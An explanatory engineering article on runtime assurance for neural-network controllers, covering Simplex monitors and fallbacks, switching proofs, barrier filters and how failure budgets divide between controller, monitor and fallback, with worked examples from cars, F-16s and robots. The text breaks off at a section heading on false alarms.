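# Runtime assurance for neural controllers: how a monitor and a fallback share the failure budget

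## What is runtime assurance, and what is a failure budget?

Runtime assurance is a way of keeping a machine safe while a component that nobody has fully verified is controlling it. A monitor compares the machine's state with limits engineers worked out beforehand, and a simpler controller takes over when the untrusted component is about to take the machine past them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists road vehicles, walking robots, spacecraft, aircraft and robot arms among the machines that already use some version of it. The untrusted component can be a human pilot or complex conventional software, but increasingly it is a neural network.

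Safety rules limit how often a dangerous failure may happen. For the worst failures of a passenger aircraft, the limit is about once in a billion flight hours. A failure budget is such a limit divided among the components that could cause the failure. Engineers can rarely show that a neural network stays within so small a share, so they want a monitor and a fallback to help meet the limit.

### The control loop and the proof

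In an ordinary control loop, sensors measure the state of the machine (airspeed, pitch, distance to the car ahead), a controller turns that state into a command, and actuators carry the command out. The cycle repeats many times a second. Control engineers call the machine "the plant". In a classical loop, the controller is a set of equations that an engineer wrote and can analyse. A neural controller is a trained network that does the same job, taking in numbers that describe the state and producing commands. Training determines its behaviour, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the complexity of such controllers often rules out a rigorous safety guarantee.

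Where a proof is possible, it is a proof about a plant model and not about the aircraft itself. The model is a set of equations that give the next state from the present state, the command and a random disturbance such as a gust:

x(t+1) = f( x(t), u(t), ω(t) )

Here x is the state, u the controller's command and ω the disturbance, which the model draws from a fixed probability distribution.

A certified probability is a proven lower bound on the chance that the neural controller keeps the system safe, given the plant model. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) uses a common form, in which the system, from every state in a given starting set, reaches a goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least p. The proof requires a function V that gives each state a positive danger score.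 V must be at most 1 on the starting states and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe ones, and it must fall on average at every step until the system reaches the goal. For p = 0.95, the score would have to climb from 1 to 20 before the system reached an unsafe state, and a positive quantity that falls on average does that with probability at most one in twenty. The bound covers every state in the starting set, including those that nobody simulated. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are right, the disturbances follow the assumed distribution, the controller receives the true state, and the system begins in the starting set. Real systems generally deviate from their models, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, and a significant deviation voids the guarantee.

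### Where one in a billion comes from

US rules for large aircraft require a catastrophic failure, one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, to be "extremely improbable". Hobbs and colleagues take the corresponding figure, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, from a 1988 advisory circular. In August 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced that circular with *System Design and Analysis*, which relates the permitted probability of a failure to its severity and covers how to calculate an average probability per flight hour. The new circular is guidance without the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another way of complying.

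The number looks arbitrary, but simple fleet arithmetic reproduces it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the calculation in a footnote. Take 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they accumulate 9.9 million flight hours, or about 10⁷. Suppose that hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions in each of ten systems, 100 in all. If the fleet is to get through its life without such an event, each condition may occur at a rate of about

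1 / (10⁷ hours × 100 conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the same figure by taking an objective of less than one accident in ten million hours for all systems together and dividing it by an assumed 100 failure conditions. It says the European regulator plans to apply the result to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

Neither derivation is very precise. With 100 conditions exactly at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures in a fleet lifetime of 10⁷ hours is one, and a popular airliner type flies far more hours than that. The figure is best treated as a convention of a sensible order of magnitude. It also applies to each failure condition separately, and a network that steers the whole aircraft could well contribute to several.

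### How far a neural controller falls short

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, trained a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units to fly a model of NASA's XV-15 from near-hover to forward flight. The XV-15 is a tilt-rotor aircraft that hovers like a helicopter and swings its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The model has three state variables (airspeed, flight-path angle and rotor tilt) and random disturbances of fixed strength. The researchers trained the controller together with its certificate, and after about 23 hours of computing they had a proof that the transition succeeds with probability at least 0.95.

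They chose the 0.95 threshold beforehand, so it is a lower bound on the probability of success, not an estimate of it. All their simulated runs succeeded, but the proof still allows a failure in one transition out of twenty. The bound is per transition and the aviation target is per hour, so comparing them requires assuming a rate of transitions. At one transition per flight hour, the proven bound is 0.05 failures per hour, fifty million times the target. This comparison is somewhat strict, because the proof counts leaving a box of permitted speeds and angles as a failure, which need not mean a crash. Simulation is not a practical way to show that the controller meets the target either. A series of n runs without a failure supports, at 95% confidence, only a failure probability below about 3/n, so showing a probability below one in a billion would take about three billion runs without a failure,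 and those runs would still only test the model.

Badings and colleagues verify neural controllers on their test problems with much higher probabilities, up to 99.9999%, or at most one failure in a million runs. With the plain danger score, V would have to rise to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones, and a steeper rise means a computer must check V on a finer grid of states. They take the logarithm of the conditions, which reduces the rise to about 14. By the same formula, a bound of one in a billion needs a rise of only about 21.

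So the main obstacle is probably the plant model rather than the remaining factor of a thousand. A proven failure probability of 10⁻⁹ means little unless the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters is comparably small, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that for an aircraft in real weather.

These doubts are older than neural networks. Littlewood and Rushby describe a position paper in which experts from certification authorities in the Americas and Europe expressed concern that no amount of careful development can give enough confidence that complex flight software is free of faults. The experts recommended fault tolerance, through either redundant and different implementations or a simple design.

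### Monitor, fallback controller and switch

Runtime assurance applies that advice to the control loop. The neural controller's command no longer goes straight to the actuators. A monitor uses the state of the system, and sometimes the proposed command, to decide whether the neural controller may keep control. A fallback controller can perform a simple safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop or flying a holding circle. A switch sends one of the two controllers' commands to the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues describe this mechanism as a filter meant to keep the system within its safety limits while changing the main controller's command as little as possible. Some designs have no hard switch and instead adjust the command only as much as safety requires.

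The monitor must trigger the fallback controller while the system is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but it is already outside the recoverable set because the brakes can't stop it in time.

A well-known example of runtime assurance occurred over Arizona in May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the untrusted controller here, and the system worked without any model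 of why the pilot had stopped flying.

The design is attractive for neural networks because its safety argument rests on the monitor, the switch and the fallback controller, whatever the main controller is. Engineers can retrain the network without verifying the other parts again. The fallback is also easier to verify than the network would be, because it only has to be safe, not fast, comfortable or efficient.

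If this works, the neural controller no longer has to meet the target alone. A *demand* is an occasion on which the controller would cause an accident unless something intervened. An accident now requires both a demand and a failure of the monitor or fallback to handle it. If demands came once in 10,000 hours and the protection missed one demand in 100,000, the accident rate would be 10⁻⁹ per hour, assuming the two numbers can be multiplied. Showing that a network is safe for 10,000 hours at a time is still hard, but it is far easier than showing that it is safe for a billion.

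Hobbs and colleagues present runtime assurance as a way to add confidence, not as a substitute for having some confidence in the main controller. They also advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts cost money, need their own supporting evidence and can fail.

### From safe upgrades to neural networks

The idea started as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems safely while they were running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) shows why factories needed it too, using the example of a plant whose researchers had found a better production process. The line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. The usual redundancy, in which several computers run the same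 program and vote, did not help. If only a minority of the computers were upgraded, the old majority would outvote the improvement, and if a majority were upgraded, the new version would win the vote even when it had a bug.

Their answer was the Simplex architecture, in which new software runs under supervision and a trusted "safety controller" is ready to take over. They demonstrated it with a personal computer that balanced an upside-down pendulum, and invited the audience to insert any bugs they liked into the control program. These changes could improve the control but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, worked out the control side and applied it to a vapour-deposition process in chip manufacturing. Later writers often date the name to that paper, though the 1995 report already used it.

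In 2001 Lui Sha turned the method into a general principle, "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. A programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one without. The fast program can rearrange the list but cannot add, delete or change items. When it finishes, a single pass checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

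Aircraft commands are harder to check, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Sha proposes the weaker test of checking whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the system carries out the command. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller that builds on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

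Aviation researchers developed the idea further. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace its history from Simplex through 2013 work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which used the name "run time assurance", to the 2017 first edition of F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft. They mention a neural network flight controller as one of the things the method could bound. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, call the same mechanism a "shield" and often use it during training. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still propose a Simplex layer at run time, for vehicles and robots that incorporate large language and vision models. Their paper is a research agenda and does not test a built system.

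In 1995, Sha and colleagues expected to relax the supervision of a new component as it proved reliable. A neural controller may never be shown to be reliable enough for that, so the monitor and the fallback have to be good enough for the whole life of the system.

### Different names for the same parts

The literature has no standard names for these parts. The table matches the names in the main sources to the four terms used above. A dash means the source has no separate name for the part.

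| Source | Neural controller | Monitor | Switch | Fallback controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues | complex controller | – | – | safety controller |
| Sha's 2001 article, as Crenshaw (2008) describes it | high-performance-control subsystem | – | – | high-assurance-control subsystem |
| Littlewood and Rushby | operational channel | monitor channel | – | higher-level fault recovery |
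| Hobbs and colleagues | primary controller | monitor | switching function | backup controller |
| Nagarajan and colleagues, on F3269 | complex function | safety monitor | RTA switch | recovery function |
| Zheng and colleagues | learning-enabled controller | runtime monitor | switching mechanism | safe controller |

The names in the last column may not show how the fallbacks differ. Hobbs and colleagues separate *recovery* controllers, which perform an emergency manoeuvre and hand control back as soon as possible, from *reversionary* controllers, which take over permanently and finish the task with reduced performance. The F-16 system uses a recovery controller. Littlewood and Rushby's monitored systems may have no automatic fallback, since the alarm can go to the pilots, who then follow their emergency procedures.

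Runtime assurance helps only if the monitor and fallback work when the neural controller fails. Littlewood and Rushby warn that a monitor may well read the same sensors as the controller it checks, so one bad sensor can mislead both. To judge how useful runtime assurance is, we therefore need to know how much it lowers the reliability required of the controller, and what must be independent of what for that reduction to be justified.

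## How does a Simplex switch keep a system safe?

A Simplex switch has to act while the system is still in the recoverable set, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. The recoverable set lies inside the safe set, which contains every state that currently breaks no safety limit. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set", which can confuse people who also read other sources.

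The recoverable set depends on the fallback. A car whose fallback can only brake has a smaller recoverable set than one whose fallback can also steer around obstacles. The largest set that any controller could keep safe is called the viability kernel, and outside it, no controller can prevent an accident.

### The switching condition and its proof

At each step of the control loop, the network proposes a command u in the present state x, and the plant model gives the next state as f(x, u, ω). For this proof the disturbance ω needs a hard limit, such as gusts of at most 15 m/s. Let W be the set of disturbances within that limit and R the recoverable set. The switching condition is:

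pass the network's command u if f(x, u, ω) is in R for every ω in W; otherwise send the fallback's command.

So the neural controller keeps control only if every state the system could reach before the next decision is still recoverable. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls a command that fails this test "unrecoverable".

R must have two properties. It contains no unsafe state, and from any state in R the fallback's command leads to another state in R, whatever disturbance in W occurs. It follows by induction that the system stays in R. The system starts in R. If it is in R at some step and the switch passes the network's command, the next state is in R because the monitor checked this. If the switch sends the fallback's command, the next state is in R by the second property. Since R contains no unsafe state, the system never becomes unsafe.

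The induction holds however the network chose its command, but it does need the following premises:

1. The plant model is right, so the real next state is always one that the monitor allowed for.
2. The disturbance stays within W.
3. The monitor knows the state to within a known error. The condition must then hold for every state consistent with the sensor readings.
4. The check finishes and the switch acts on time, or the check looks far enough ahead to cover the delay.
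5. The fallback computes the commands that the proof assumed, and the actuators carry them out.

The system must also start in R, and the list of unsafe states must be complete. A proof in time steps leaves a smaller gap, because it covers only the instant of each step. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a trajectory could leave the safe set between steps, and suggest finer steps or a slightly tighter safety limit.

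The second premise requires a limit on disturbances such as wind or sensor noise, but many models describe these with a bell curve, which has no upper limit. The designer then has to choose a limit, and the chance of exceeding it uses up part of the failure budget.

### A car braking for an obstacle

Take a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with a fallback that brakes at 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

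v² / (2a) = 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m.

The recoverable set therefore contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/12.

A switch at exactly 33.3 m would come too late, because checking and switching take time. Suppose the monitor measures the state every 0.1 s and needs up to 0.1 s to finish a check. A result can then arrive 0.1 s after its measurement, and the next one 0.1 s later, so each "safe" verdict must remain valid for 0.2 s after the measurement. At constant speed the car covers 4 m in that time, so the switch must come by 37.3 m. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) includes this delay in its induction proof, where each check must cover two measurement intervals plus the time the fallback needs.

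The switching condition must account for every reachable state, including those in which the car speeds up before it brakes. If the network could accelerate at 3 m/s² during those 0.2 s, the car would be doing 20.6 m/s when the brakes came on, and the switch would have to happen by 39.4 m. If the speed reading could also be 0.5 m/s too low and the distance reading 1 m too high, that distance would rise to 42.3 m.

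Without a margin, a car that switched at 37.3 m would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s on a wet road where the brakes could slow it at only 5 m/s². But every extra metre of margin makes the monitor more often override a network that was about to brake anyway.

### Computing the recoverable set

For the car, school physics gives the recoverable set. For most machines, finding it is the hardest part of the design.

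The classical tool is a Lyapunov function V, which is positive everywhere except at a target state. V falls whenever the fallback is in control, so if it starts below some level c, it stays below c. The engineer looks for the largest c at which all states with V ≤ c are safe, and that region is a valid recoverable set. At run time, the monitor only has to evaluate V at the predicted next state. The drawback is that V is usually quadratic, which makes the region an ellipse. An ellipse inside a rectangular safety limit leaves out the corners, even where the fallback could cope with them.

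A barrier function has to meet a weaker condition. It is a function h that is positive inside the region and zero on its edge. The only requirement is that h does not fall when the system is on the edge, so the system can move freely inside. Hobbs and colleagues say that both kinds of function are usually hard to find. Software can find them automatically when the equations of motion are polynomials, but this takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

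A third method divides the state space into a grid and works backwards from the unsafe states. It can trace the boundary much more accurately, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, and an F-16 model with 16 variables would need 10³².

Another approach checks one state at a time instead of computing the whole set. The monitor simulates the fallback from the state that the network's command would lead to, and checks that the system stays safe until it reaches a small "backup set" where it can remain indefinitely, such as a car at rest. The F-16's ground collision system works this way. It predicts the path of its one roll-and-pull manoeuvre and acts when that path comes within a safety buffer of the mapped terrain. A fallback can also include several manoeuvres, and a related system for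 mid-air collisions considers nine. One popular design lets the pilot or network continue until only one manoeuvre would still work, and then flies it.

When there are disturbances, the monitor has to compute a tube that contains every path the system could take, not just one simulated path, and finish before the next decision. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, in *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, tried this on a one-tenth-scale racing car with learned steering. Every 50 ms, their monitor spent up to 25 ms computing boxes that covered the car's possible positions over the next second. If time remained, it repeated the calculation with finer steps. The car still crashed 93 times in 1,440 simulated runs of up to a minute on a track with six traffic cones.

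Two of the premises above were not met. The fallback was a simple gap-following program that nobody had verified. More importantly, the monitor checked whether holding the network's current steering command for a second would cause a collision, not whether the fallback could still recover. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car could therefore enter a state from which a collision was unavoidable. Of the 93 crashes, 53 happened at the top speed with networks trained by imitation, and a longer lookahead eliminated those in later tests. The real car did not crash in 80 runs, but its track had no cones, and the network was in control for only about 9% to 26% of the time.

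The experiment also shows how the timing premise can fail on ordinary hardware. The real car's computer ran standard Linux, which does not guarantee when a task will finish. Up to 1.7% of the checks were late when each was allowed 10 ms, and fewer than 0.1% were late when each was allowed 25 ms.

Recent work tries to match the permissiveness of online checking with less computation. Henzinger and colleagues start from a barrier function that is a neural network. Proving such a function correct everywhere can be impractical. After two hours, a specialised verifier had not finished checking one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The researchers' monitor verifies the function only over the states the system could reach soon. In a simulated satellite rendezvous with six state variables, this took under 16 ms per step on average, within the 100 ms control interval, even with a 20-second lookahead.

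The monitor found a fault in the eight-layer barrier function in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second lookahead, and in 164 of them with a 20-second lookahead. A warning means that the function is wrong somewhere the satellite could reach, not that the satellite was about to crash. Henzinger and colleagues concede that the fallback may not react in time if the system is already near the edge of the certified region. Their timing figures are also averages, whereas the proof requires every check to finish on time.

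In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) instead do nearly all the computation beforehand. Their wheeled delivery robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path. How far it can stray and still recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they computed a separate set of recoverable states for each range of curvature. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and treats a state as safe only if it is recoverable for every bend the robot may meet during a recovery. Each decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a 50 ms control period.

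They also used two fallbacks, a slow one that can recover from larger errors and a faster one. In simulation, using both let the main controller stray 0.44 m on average before an override, compared with 0.41 m and 0.39 m when each fallback was used alone.

In the same experiments, the researchers tested the switching condition by reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds at a time. Looking one step ahead always kept the robot within its one-metre limit in 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof. On the real robot, whose wheels can slip, one step failed in every configuration. With ten steps, the robot stayed within the limit when either fallback was used alone, but exceeded it three times when both were used together. Only a lookahead of 15 steps, or 0.75 s, worked throughout. The researchers tuned this extra margin by experiment, as the proof does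 not determine its size.

### Giving control back without chatter

After an override, the monitor has to determine when to return control to the network. In the original Simplex design, the network stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. That is safe, but a delivery robot is not much use if one odd command disables its network until someone intervenes.

The opposite extreme is to return control as soon as the switching condition holds again. The network will then probably repeat the command that caused the override, and control will switch back and forth every few steps, which engineers call chatter. Chatter wears out actuators and gives passengers an unpleasant ride. On paper, it does not make the system unsafe, because the inductive safety proof does not depend on which controller was in charge at the previous step.

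The usual remedy is hysteresis, which requires the network to meet a stricter condition to regain control than to keep it. Phan and colleagues use it on a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m, which allows 0.2 m for braking, 0.2 m for clearance and 0.01 m for what the sensors might miss. The network gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at full speed, so another override cannot follow immediately.

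In the earlier car example, if the switch returned control only once the car was 20 m beyond the switching distance, the network would have about a second at 20 m/s before the next override.

A switch can also use tests other than distance to decide when to return control to the network. Phan and colleagues also describe simulating the network for some time ahead and returning control only if no override would occur. Musau and colleagues wait until the network, while not in control, has proposed safe commands for 25 periods (1.25 s). Jäger and colleagues wait until the robot is well inside a small central region, and found that how deep inside made no systematic difference. The F-16's system ends its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain.

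### Neural Simplex: retraining after an override

Hysteresis limits how often control switches between the network and the fallback, but it does not correct the network's mistake. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, uses each override to retrain the network. While the fallback is in control, the network runs in "shadow mode". It keeps proposing commands, but they go only to a simulator, which works out what each would have done to the machine. A reinforcement learning algorithm then updates the network, with a large penalty for unrecoverable commands.

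In their main experiment, the rover had to reach a target among 12 round obstacles, using 32 distance sensors. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units and had already trained for five million steps. Reaching the target earned 10,000 points, and an unrecoverable command lost 20,000. Every other step carried a small penalty, which was larger when the target was far away. The researchers then ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps in total, each of which produced one update to the network.

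To measure the effect, they tested the network without any protection from the same 1,000 starting points before and after retraining:

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before | After 20,000 updates | After 50,000 | After about 71,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because they concentrated on situations the rover met, including those where it had just gone wrong.

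How training handles unrecoverable commands can affect whether a network later issues them. In a separate test, Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an upside-down pendulum, some of them behind a filter that replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command. The networks that learned from these replacements later issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that were penalized for such commands instead did so in none. Training only on corrected commands apparently does nothing to discourage bad ones.

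The rover result is limited because the obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, and the retrained network still failed in 8 of 1,000 runs. Retraining makes overrides rarer but does not strengthen the safety proof, which does not rely on the network. It may also complicate the wider safety case, because test results for the old network do not automatically apply to the new one.

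Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, where the fallback can only switch off the insulin pump. The worst danger is too much insulin, and no controller can remove insulin from a patient, so the monitor has to act while the insulin already delivered is still harmless. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback stepped in during 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

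### Black-box Simplex: checking the plan

Neural Simplex still needs a fallback with a proof. For a group of fast aircraft sharing the same airspace, such a fallback is very hard to write. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove the requirement. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) Their fallback can be any planner, including another neural network, and it is allowed to be wrong. Each step goes as follows:

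1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The planner extends it into a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and should leave the system safe for good.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the system stays safe throughout, and would stay safe if the last command repeated forever, the monitor stores the new sequence in place of the old one.
4. The actuators receive the first command of the stored sequence.

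If the new plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays in place and its next command goes to the actuators. The induction is now over plans. The system must start with a plan that is safe forever, and the monitor replaces a plan only with another that is also safe forever, so at every step it holds a plan that is safe forever from the present state.

This theorem would hold even if the monitor rejected every new plan, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second theorem about usefulness. The main controller keeps control throughout if three conditions hold: its commands are always recoverable, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

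They tested the design on simulated F-16s. The aircraft started evenly spaced around a circle, and the main controller sent each one straight towards the opposite side, so they would all have met in the middle. The fallback planner used neural networks that compress the tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu deals with one intruder at a time, so the researchers crudely adapted it to larger groups by making each aircraft respond to the closest threat.

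With three aircraft on a circle 90,000 feet across, the networks alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the standard 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. Black-box Simplex, set to require 1,500 feet, kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone were again unsafe. The monitored system kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet, and the aircraft fell into an unprogrammed pattern like traffic on a roundabout.

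With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but overcautious, keeping the aircraft 5,342 feet apart. Adding the monitor reduced the separation to 1,600 feet and let the aircraft fly much closer to their intended straight lines.

The monitor must now establish what a proof about the fallback would have, so the simulator, the plant model and the test for "safe forever" all have to be right. In the F-16 runs, the monitor checked a single simulated path with no wind or sensor error. For a simpler group of seven robots, the researchers included bounded errors, and the calculation took about 2 ms.

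A slow check makes the aircraft follow their stored plans more often, but it does not make this design unsafe. On a laptop, the F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. One processor simulating all 15 aircraft in turn would cover only about seven seconds of each aircraft's flight in a two-second decision period, so a real system would probably need to run the simulations in parallel.

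### Barrier filters: correcting the command

Both designs choose between two complete commands. A barrier filter is one of the designs that adjust the command instead of switching, and Hobbs and colleagues call the technique "active set invariance filtering". It uses a barrier function h and permits only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far inside the safe region h is large, so the condition allows almost anything. Near the edge h is close to zero, so it may hardly fall at all. Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to the network's. When the command enters the equations of motion linearly, this is a small standard optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step.

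The car makes the difference from a switch visible. Take h = d − v²/12, the distance left over after braking, and γ = 1 per second. At 20 m/s the condition limits the car's acceleration as follows:

| Distance to obstacle | What the filter permits at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 63.3 m | acceleration up to 3 m/s² |
| 53.3 m | no acceleration |
| 43.3 m | braking at 3 m/s² or harder |
| 33.3 m | full braking at 6 m/s² |

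A Simplex switch doesn't intervene until about 37 m, then brakes as hard as it can. The filter starts to slow a cruising car at 53 m and increases the braking gradually. A larger γ makes the filter act later and more abruptly. With γ = 5, it would first slow the car at 37.3 m. The table leaves out delay and sensing error, which both a switch and a filter have to allow for.

Researchers disagree about how smoothly filters work in practice. Hobbs and colleagues credit them with eliminating chatter. Jäger and colleagues list chatter as one of their main faults, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe region can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, because the smoothness result assumes exact states and continuous time, which a real controller doesn't have.

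A more serious problem is that the optimisation may have no solution. This can happen when the actuators are too weak to meet the condition or when two safety constraints conflict. A barrier function that accounts for the actuator limits rules out the first case, but finding one is as hard as finding a recoverable set. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution, which brings back part of the Simplex design.

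The proof also needs much the same evidence. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) worked out how a neural controller behind a barrier filter could meet two US military airworthiness criteria that are otherwise impractical for a neural network. The evidence they list includes reviewed models of the vehicle, a table of disturbance limits, documented delays and a checked derivation of the barrier functions. They note that their argument for the criterion on hazardous software behaviour covers only hazards that the filter's safety constraints rule out. For example, a filter that keeps an aircraft above the ground does not prevent a collision with another aircraft unless its constraints also cover that hazard.

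### When the system cannot stop

The proof only requires that the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely, whether it stops or keeps moving. A car can brake to a halt, and engineers can easily show that a stationary car stays safe. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, but it can repeat a safe motion, such as a holding circle. A spacecraft near a space station can drift around it on a closed path that uses no thrust. In the F-16 experiment, the initial stored plan was for every aircraft to circle clockwise forever. Later plans could end with the aircraft flying straight and steadily moving apart.

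A repeating motion, such as flying in a circle, is harder to prove safe than a standstill. The circle is a thin line in the state space, and even a slight gust pushes the aircraft off it, so the fallback has to steer back towards it. Engineers also have to prove that a band of states around the circle is safe. The whole band must stay clear of terrain and other traffic.

The aircraft also can't circle indefinitely, because it will run out of fuel. Mehmood and colleagues describe circling as a way to allow time for human intervention, which is reasonable if a human is available. Otherwise the fallback has to be able to land. In one of their spacecraft examples, Hobbs and colleagues include remaining fuel in the state and treat running out as a safety violation. Designers could do the same for an aircraft. The recoverable set would then contain only states from which the aircraft can still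 reach a runway, and it would shrink with every circle.

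## How is the failure budget divided between controller, monitor and fallback?

The safety proof for a switch shows that the system stays safe if certain premises hold, but it doesn't include the probability that they hold. In service, any of them can fail. For example, a sensor error may keep the monitor from detecting a danger, or a gust may be stronger than the fallback can handle. To check whether a system with runtime assurance meets a target such as 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, engineers must estimate how often each failure happens and add up the estimates.

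### The event tree

An event tree starts with an event and follows each way it could develop. In runtime assurance the starting event is either a demand or a false alarm.

Demands arise at a rate of λ per hour. The monitor misses a demand with probability m, and by definition a missed demand ends in an accident. With probability 1 − m, the monitor catches the demand and the fallback takes over, but the fallback fails with probability f.

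False alarms arise at a rate of φ per hour. The network was not about to do any harm, but the fallback now has control anyway, and it fails with probability g. Adding up the branches that end in an accident gives

accident rate = λ[m + (1 − m)f] + φg.

Coverage is the fraction of demands in which the monitor and fallback together prevent the accident. It equals (1 − m)(1 − f). The term in square brackets equals one minus the coverage.

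Littlewood and Rushby also work with a rate of demands. A monitor runs many times a second and very few checks are demands, so independent demands closely follow a Poisson process, the standard model for rare random events. A neural network's demands may well not be independent, since one unfamiliar situation can produce a long run of bad commands. The formula still gives the average accident rate if the analyst counts the whole run as one demand and takes m as the chance that the monitor fails to act in time during it.

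The probability f includes design errors in the fallback, as well as the chance that the fallback is already broken when the monitor switches to it or breaks while in control. Suppose its hardware fails on average once in 100,000 hours and engineers test it every ten hours. The chance that it is broken at a random moment is then about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A two-hour flight to another airport under the fallback adds 2 × 10⁻⁵. The total is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, so an f of 10⁻⁴ would leave little room for design errors or anything else.

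### Two worked budgets

The values in this example are hypothetical. The network makes one demand per 1,000 hours (λ = 10⁻³), the monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours (φ = 10⁻²), and m, f and g are all 10⁻⁴.

| Branch | Formula | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, monitor misses it | λm | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Demand, monitor catches it, fallback fails | λ(1 − m)f | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| False alarm, fallback fails | φg | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
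| **All accidents** | | **1.2 × 10⁻⁶** |

The total is about one accident in 830,000 hours, and false alarms cause five-sixths of these accidents. A perfect network, with no demands, would lower the total only to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Keeping the same network and making false alarms ten times rarer would lower it to 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The formula also works backwards, from a target to the number of demands the network may make. Take a target of 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour and a better monitor, with one false alarm per 10,000 hours (φ = 10⁻⁴). False alarms now use up 10⁻⁸, which leaves 9 × 10⁻⁸ for demands. Each demand leads to an accident with probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴, so

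λ = 9 × 10⁻⁸ / (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour,

or one demand in about 2,200 hours. If the monitor raised one false alarm per 1,000 hours instead, false alarms alone would use up the whole target. For the airliner target of 10⁻⁹, one false alarm in 100,000 hours would be enough to do so, unless g were also lower.

### What a false alarm costs

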